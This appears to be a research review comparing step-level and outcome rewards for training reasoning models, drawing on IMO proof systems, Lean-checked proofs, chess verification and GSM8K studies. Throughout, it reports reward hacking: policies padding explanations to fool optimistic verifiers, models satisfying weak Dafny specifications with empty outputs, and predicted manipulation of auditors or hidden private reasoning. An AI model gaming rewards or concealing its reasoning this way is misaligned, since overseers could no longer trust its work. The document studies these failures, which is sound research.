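| Model | IMO-ProofBench (%) | ProofBench (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
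| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Learning from the grader added almost nothing on one proof benchmark and nearly 12 points on the other. Search added about 17 points on each, but used 22 times as many tokens.

The last column is the most convincing. IMO-AnswerBench is scored on final answers, and the policy gained 10 points there although its training included no reward for answers, so it can't have achieved that gain by fooling a grader. Some of the gain may still have little to do with better mathematics, because learning to finish within the length limit would raise all three scores. After imitation, the model often rambled until it hit that limit, and early in reinforcement learning around 60% of its attempts did.

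An experienced evaluator also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with the automatic grades on most problems but disagreed strongly on one computation-heavy proof. Gemini 3 Pro assigned those benchmark grades, so the agreement is weaker evidence about the reliability of GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward.

### The Nemotron system at IMO 2026

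In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA tried a similar method on a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, and made two new versions of it. One learned to imitate about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and judging proofs, built around the output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other learned by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. Its reward was based on DeepSeek's but left out the self-assessment term, so the reward depended only on the critic's score for the proof.

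In July 2026, the system entered the IMO officially and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Chinese company's model got a perfect score that year.

#### Training or search?

The contest system combined the original model and both new versions. They wrote 384 proofs per problem, judged each one 16 times, and revised the best for up to eight rounds. To see what training contributed, Moshkov and colleagues also ran each version alone on 30 other problems, worth 210 points in total. A panel of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the results.

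| Proofs counted | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the first round | 34 | 47 | 70 | 91 |
| Accepted within eight rounds | 145 | 152 | 147 | 167 |
| Best proof for every problem, after eight rounds | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

Search made by far the largest difference, raising the original model's score from 34 points to 145. The gain from reinforcement learning on critic scores was 13 points in the first round and 7 after eight rounds. If we count the best proof for every problem, the gain from reinforcement learning was 18 points, or between two and three full solutions.

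Even in this comparison, some of the 18 points may come from better judging rather than better proof writing, because each version also judged and revised its own proofs. When acceptance required eight unanimous judgements, the original model accepted 32% of the proofs that the jury considered incorrect, and the version trained by reinforcement learning accepted 12%.

### Blind spots that critics share

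At the end of the contest, the system's own verifier put its total at about 32 points. A jury of three models from other companies graded the proofs afterwards and also gave about 32. Both totals were too high, entirely because of Problems 3 and 6. The jury normally takes the lowest of its three grades, so even the lowest grades were too high.

The critics' total was only about 2 points too high. The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the critics gave about 4 points to the other two, where the official graders gave 2. Both sets of critics scored these proofs as incomplete but gave them too much credit. Part of the gap could also come from the marking, because the official graders had marking schemes and the critics didn't. Moshkov and colleagues call the error a shared blind spot, which is plausible, but two problems are very little evidence.

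On the 30 test problems, the search accepted 25 proofs. The outside jury gave 23 of them full marks, one 6 points, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 assumes a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three Nemotron versions had judged this proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

More judgements only help if they fail on different proofs. Moshkov and colleagues' figures for accepting proofs show how much a well-chosen pair can gain, and what it costs:

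| Judges | Full-mark judgements required | Incorrect proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Imitation version | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

The jury decided which proofs were correct, so an error that the jury also misses doesn't appear in the 1.1%.

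Rejecting four in five correct proofs is tolerable in a search because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better. Used as a training reward, the same rule would give no reward to most of the policy's correct proofs.

If a critic overrates certain proofs, training with its scores as the reward teaches the policy to write more of them. If researchers track progress with a second critic that overrates the same proofs, its scores will rise too, and training will appear to be working.

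That risk is real because critics often learn from one another. NVIDIA's imitation version learned to judge proofs from a DeepSeek model. The final training of DeepSeek's verifier used labels that the verifier had helped produce. Gemini 3 Pro wrote QED-Nano's grading schemes and also graded its proofs at the end. Tests with known answers, such as IMO-AnswerBench, and occasional grading by people are therefore much more useful than another model's assessment.

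### Credit for part of a proof

The method in *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does give different parts of a proof different credit. The paper uses "critic" in its older sense, for a model that predicts the final reward. Here the policy is also the critic. It reads an unfinished proof and predicts the score that the finished one will get, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Training starts from a partly written proof. The policy writes several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and each gets

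advantage = predicted score at its end − average predicted score of the group

The continuations don't have to reach the end of the proof, which saves a lot of computation. The method uses a prediction only after the policy has solved the problem at least once and recent predictions have been close to the real scores. Otherwise it finishes the proofs and has them judged as usual. It therefore can't help with problems that the policy has never solved.

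Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on QED-Nano's problems. Their method's best score on IMO-ProofBench was 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, and the method passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. These scores aren't comparable with QED-Nano's, because Qu and colleagues measured 20.4% for the same model before any training.

The result is encouraging for finer credit, but a 10,000-token chunk is far longer than a step. When Wen and colleagues cut the chunks to 2,000 tokens, progress levelled off earlier. The credit also measures expected success rather than correctness, and because it predicts a judge's scores, it can reproduce the judge's mistakes.

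### Exact step labels from formal provers

A formal prover avoids the critic's mistakes. The best known is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the policy writes its proofs in Lean and earns a reward for each tactic (a command that advances the proof) and another for the finished proof. The step labels are exact, and the method brought consistent gains for two models on two benchmarks. However, the best size for the tactic rewards varied between models and datasets, and the paper doesn't compare tactic rewards with rewards from a trained PRM. The models also write only Lean code, without the long informal reasoning that most current models rely on.

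Checking also takes time. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, found that Lean took about 420 seconds to check 1,024 proofs, even with 64 checks running at once. This was 40% of the time for each update. Some checks timed out, and when the researchers allowed longer, 58% of the cases they could resolve were valid proofs, so an exact checker can still withhold rewards from correct work.

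They trained language models to predict Lean's verdict, with 87.8% accuracy, and used the predictions as rewards when Lean hadn't finished after about 90 seconds. Each update took 31% less time. After one pass through the data, the policy proved 62.2% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 62.4% when trained with Lean alone. The critic was wrong about one time in eight, but its errors did no visible harm, probably because Lean still supplied many of the rewards.

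#### What translation costs

Most reasoning isn't written in Lean and must be translated before Lean can check it. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles and write Lean proofs alongside its reasoning. Only 14% of its outputs on the hard puzzles earned the full reward. The proofs that passed were often a single all-purpose command with little connection to the written argument.

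They then required less of the model, which only had to write each step's conclusion in formal notation and list the rule and earlier steps it relied on. A prover checked whether the conclusion followed. In the pen problem, a step might state that the change is 20 − 12 = 7, citing the cost and the payment, and the prover would reject it.

The reward was 1 if the answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was right but some step failed, and 0.1 if only the format was right. The policy therefore received one number per solution, even though every step had an exact label. After training with this reward, 76% of solutions to the hard puzzles had a right answer and sound reasoning, as graded by GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 22% after training on answers alone. Answer accuracy was about the same, at 93% and 91%.

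These puzzles are unusually easy to translate because a program generated them and the model received the premises already in formal notation. In ordinary problems, the translation can be wrong, and a prover can't check whether a formal premise matches the meaning of the original problem. Chen and colleagues also point out that the formal steps may leave out part of the written reasoning.

A correct translation can still fail because the two languages treat missing information differently. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), Lean's results matched a logic benchmark's labels on 99.0% of the true statements but only 36.6% of the false ones. The benchmark counts a statement as false if it doesn't follow from the premises, whereas Lean requires a proof that it is false. If the premises never mention whether Anna has a dog, the benchmark counts "Anna has a dog" as false, but Lean can't prove it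 true or false.

Another option is to use the prover only to train a critic, which can then read ordinary language. *LeanPRM* does this with labels grounded in Lean. For a flawed proof, the critic's step reward is the share of correct steps it accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. A critic that accepts 90% and catches 70% gets 0.63, and one that marks every step correct gets 0. The step reward makes up 70% of the total, and the reward for the verdict on the whole proof makes up the other 30%. With this approach, only the critic's training data has to be translated, but the finished critic can again make mistakes.

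### Evidence from outside mathematics

Evidence from other fields is thin, and the most informative study uses a narrow task. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. An explanation cites facts such as the user's role or the destination of the data. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered and correctly score both the reasons and the decision.

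They then trained the policy for 150 updates with worse rewards and tracked the true score, which started at 0.731.

| What the reward measured | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cited facts were exactly the ones that mattered | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the cited facts included the ones that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 |
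| Whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two rewards in the middle rows don't penalise irrelevant facts, so the policy cited more of them. One explanation late in training listed eight facts when only three mattered. The reward for the decision alone gave no signal in 137 of the 150 updates, because the policy already got nearly every decision right.

Before training, the researchers tested how often each reward preferred the worse of two explanations. The "enough to determine the decision" reward did so 21% of the time, and a reward with heavy random noise did so 31% of the time. But the noise only weakened the signal and didn't teach the policy to pad. It therefore matters whether a critic's errors favour something the policy can easily do more of. In ten further runs with other settings, policies trained on the "enough" reward always ended with a lower true score than policies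 trained on the exact reward. The gap varied in size and was clear in seven runs.

Using a language-model judge did no harm in this study, but the judge only had to identify which facts an explanation cited. A program then compared those facts with the correct ones. It is much harder to judge whether a legal argument or an experiment is sound.

Exact checking isn't enough by itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs a computer can check against a formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

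## Does step supervision make the reasoning sounder?

A policy can learn to get more answers right without reasoning any better. Step supervision, or feedback on individual steps, might also reduce the number of false or unjustified steps behind those answers, which is why some researchers consider it a safer way to train AI.

### The safety argument

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, set out the argument for step supervision in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. An outcome-based system learns whatever leads to a high final score. If the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, gaming it will eventually be easier for a capable enough system than doing the task. A process-based system splits the task into steps that people understand, and each step gets direct feedback. Ought called this "safety by construction", because training doesn't depend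 on an outcome measure that the system could game. Ought also expected this approach to help with long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where outcome data is difficult or impossible to collect.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, a later change in a user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage this manipulation.

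Lightman and colleagues applied the argument to mathematical reasoning, calling process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, and this loss in performance is known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues described the tax as negative because their critic trained on step labels picked more right answers than the one trained on outcomes. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes the method as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But the study didn't train a policy on its step labels, so it can't show whether doing so would make a policy's reasoning sounder.

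The argument also doesn't cover everything that researchers call a process reward. Labels from sampled continuations, for example, are outcome feedback given one step at a time. Many training methods also credit a step with the rewards of later steps, which brings back an incentive to influence later judgements.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* raises a different objection, that an AI trained on auditors' verdicts about its proposed steps learns to propose steps that look good to them. The essay predicts that the AI's explanations will become subtly manipulative over time, and false where the auditors can't check them. It still argues that this is much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape. It also predicts a very high alignment tax for more capable systems, because training an AI only on how its next step looks gives it no incentive to make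 the project succeed.

When a critic replaces the human auditor, the policy learns to write steps that the critic labels correct, which may still be wrong. Some policies trained with process reward models (PRMs) learned to get high scores for elaborate wrong solutions.

### An early test on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues tested process and outcome supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the solutions show every step. Another version never trained on those solutions. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, with five worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones with the right answer. This procedure, which they repeated for up to five rounds, is a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration.

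The paper also trained two critics. The outcome-trained critic learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. The step-trained critic started from the outcome-trained one and then learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. In some runs, the policy trained on the outputs a critic scored highest. The outcome-trained critic selected the best of 96 whole solutions, while the step-trained critic selected the best of 96 candidates for each step.

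Human raters then read 200 solutions with right answers from each system. The last column shows how many contained at least one wrong step.

| What the policy learned from | How the system chose its answer | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then its own right answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
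| Its own right answers | Outcome-trained critic | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained critic | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained critic | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then its own right answers | Outcome-trained critic | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| The outcome-trained critic's choices | Outcome-trained critic | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then the outcome-trained critic's choices | Outcome-trained critic | 12.7 | 3.4 |
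| Human solutions, then the step-trained critic's choices | Step-trained critic | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two policies got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the one that learned from its own correct answers made far more reasoning errors. In one case, it correctly concluded that someone needs 12 face masks for two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of reasoning errors requires step feedback or a critic that imitates it. Their outcome-trained critic did imitate it, with scores that matched the human step labels on 85% of steps but the final-answer labels it had learned from on only 77%. They suspect this is because it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Fan and colleagues later relied on a similar effect to train TIPS.

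The table supports step rewards less than that conclusion suggests. When the step-trained critic chose the answer, the rate of reasoning errors was 3.5% before the policy trained on the critic's choices and 3.8% afterwards. Most of the improvement came from imitating human solutions and from using a critic to choose among finished solutions. The clearest benefit from training on a critic's choices was the drop in reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%, and that critic was trained without step labels.

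Uesato and colleagues also report that every policy trained directly on final answers had a high rate of reasoning errors, at least 12.4%. But the policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7% when a critic chose its answers, so training on final answers didn't undo what the policy had learned from people.

These figures come from human raters rather than a model, but they are noisy. The rates for the first two policies are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of supervision to differ less in mathematics than in other domains, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

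### Right answers with wrong steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding answers alone also encourages sound reasoning. This is plausible because sound solutions reach the right answer more often. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. Under GRPO, sound solutions get an average advantage of about +0.70 and unsound ones about −0.70. Training on outcomes can therefore make sound reasoning more common, even though an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage, about +0.90, as a sound one that does.

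In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four people study such cases in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on outcomes. The most common fault was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. In 21 cases the policy jumped to the right result without deriving it, which the researchers call a miracle step. They then had the policy answer these problems without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the others, which suggests that the policy had partly memorized the answers.

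Larger models made similar mistakes. On a set of 32 problems, GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. The problems were chosen because the small policy had reached all of its right answers to them through unsound reasoning, so these rates would be lower on ordinary problems. Mang and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward model that graded the whole solution against criteria for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71%, but the reward model didn't label individual steps.

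#### Attaching a rubric to steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single reward for a whole solution is wrong for its individual steps. A language model judged every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It marked 18.2% of steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% as right in solutions with a wrong answer.

Those percentages depend on an unnamed judge, and Xie and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. The judge received the correct final answer and instructions to assume that all earlier steps were correct. It could therefore label a step as right even if the step copied an earlier mistake, which helps explain the 49.9%. It also found no wrong step in 18 solutions with wrong answers. Some of these may have been unfinished, but the judge must have missed a mistake in any that were finished.

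To reward steps separately, Xie and colleagues first had GPT-5 attempt each training problem several times. GPT-5 then compared its right and wrong attempts and wrote a rubric of about seven or eight items, which list steps a solution should contain, mistakes to avoid and optional insights. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, decides which items apply and assigns each one to a step. The advantage for every token in a step is

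advantage = usual advantage from the answer check + (step's rubric points − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one of four solutions to the pen problem subtracts correctly in step 3 and earns 0.4 rubric points, while the other three make the listed mistake and each lose 1 point. The rubric raises the correct step's advantage by about 1.73 and lowers each faulty step's by about 0.58. If all four solutions earn the same points for step 1, the rubric adds nothing there, so a correct first step in a wrong solution keeps the negative advantage it got from the answer check. The method matches steps by number, so it may compare steps that do different things in different solutions.

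The policy trained this way averaged 72.5% on six sets of math problems, compared with 69.0% for a policy that received the same kind of rubric as a single score. To test soundness, Xie and colleagues had a language model judge the steps of one attempt at each of 30 AIME 2025 problems. The share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

All 14 right answers from the policy trained with step rewards had sound reasoning, and 10 of 12 did with a single score. The difference is only four soundly reasoned solutions, and it is partly due to higher accuracy. The paper describes its policy as the only one with no wrong steps behind its right answers, but the untrained model's four right answers had none either. The comparison doesn't include a policy rewarded only for its final answers, so it can't show that step rewards make reasoning sounder than that kind of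 training does.

Two of the researchers checked the rubric judge used in training and agreed with it on 89.3% of 664 decisions about whether a rubric item applied. When the researchers and the judge both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time, so about one rubric item in five may reward or penalise the wrong step.

### Exact checks against a model's opinion

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoided a judge by training policies on chess, where a program can check many claims about a position. They first fine-tuned each policy on 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format. For several candidate moves, these state whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts these claims and compares them with the rules of chess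 or with analysis by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The policy earns

reward = correct format + quality of the chosen move + weighted average of the claim scores

During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim that the policy still gets wrong most often. Kim and colleagues call the method verifiable process supervision (VPS). The table compares VPS with GRPO that omits the claim scores. "Consistent" means that the policy chose the move with the highest chance of winning according to its own analysis.

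| Policy and training | Best move found (%) | Average error in stated winning chances (points) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome rewards | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, then VPS | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome rewards | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
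| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then VPS | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

This is the strongest evidence that rewarding steps can make written reasoning more accurate. A program measured the accuracy, and the outcome-only runs started from the same fine-tuned models. But VPS was rewarded for the same kinds of claim that the test measures. The test also counts an error of 100 points whenever the policy doesn't state a winning chance, so some of the apparent decline under outcome rewards may come from the policy no longer stating them.

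Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy was almost the same with VPS (76.3%) and outcome rewards (76.0%), but 90.5% of calculations were correct with VPS, compared with 65.8% with outcome rewards. The outcome-reward figure was slightly higher than the 63.8% measured after fine-tuning, although the abstract says that outcome rewards made the arithmetic worse. Agreement between the reasoning and the final answer did fall with outcome rewards, from 82.1% to 62.1%.

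Exact checks cover only what a program can extract. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a policy on logic problems using machine-checked proofs, but notes that its checks don't verify every step written in ordinary language.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained another chess policy using GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to score its reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other models then rated the results from 1 to 5.

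| Reward for the reasoning | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Exact checks | 3.42 | 3.50 |

The reasoning trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores was no better by these ratings than reasoning trained without such a reward, and it was clearly worse by GPT-4o's ratings. The policy's output often read like thinking out loud. Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge scored an exploratory, self-questioning style as careful work and gave too little weight to whether the claims were true.

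That explanation is based on reading examples, and the ratings come from models too. The rating instructions favour analyses that name moves and give precise numbers, which VPS had learned to do before reinforcement learning began, so format accounts for some of its lead. A human annotator's scores for 50 analyses correlated well with those of Claude Opus 4.6, but that model didn't rate this comparison. The critic was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one might provide a better reward.

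### Presented and private reasoning

Sound written steps don't necessarily explain how a model reached its answer. VPS made the chess analyses much more accurate, but the policies chose the best move only slightly more often than after outcome training. Uesato and colleagues noted that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal calculations, not its text. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that one can't verify that a written chain of reasoning was necessary for the answer.

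Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed a partial test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If a policy gives "8" a probability of 0.95 before writing anything about the pen problem, and that probability never changes, the reasoning scores zero for importance even if every line is correct. They also test whether GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

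After a 3-billion-parameter policy was trained on outcomes, its reasoning was less important on 19 of 40 tasks and less sufficient for GPT-4o-mini on 17. Importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both without lowering accuracy, as did fine-tuning on a few good examples before outcome training. In Kim and colleagues' chess runs, however, outcome rewards made the reasoning less consistent even after fine-tuning.

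Many current models also write private reasoning before the solution they present to the user. A critic that reads only the solution can check whether its argument holds, but not whether the model relied on that argument. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* describes an AI that brainstorms unseen for five hours and then proposes an email. People could audit the email carefully and still know nothing about the brainstorming.

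If the critic also reads the model's private reasoning, penalising what it finds there can teach the model to hide that reasoning. Developers can instead reward only the presented steps and leave the private reasoning alone. This makes sense for a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It isn't enough when an agent explains why it took an action, since the explanation can be sound even if the agent acted for another reason.
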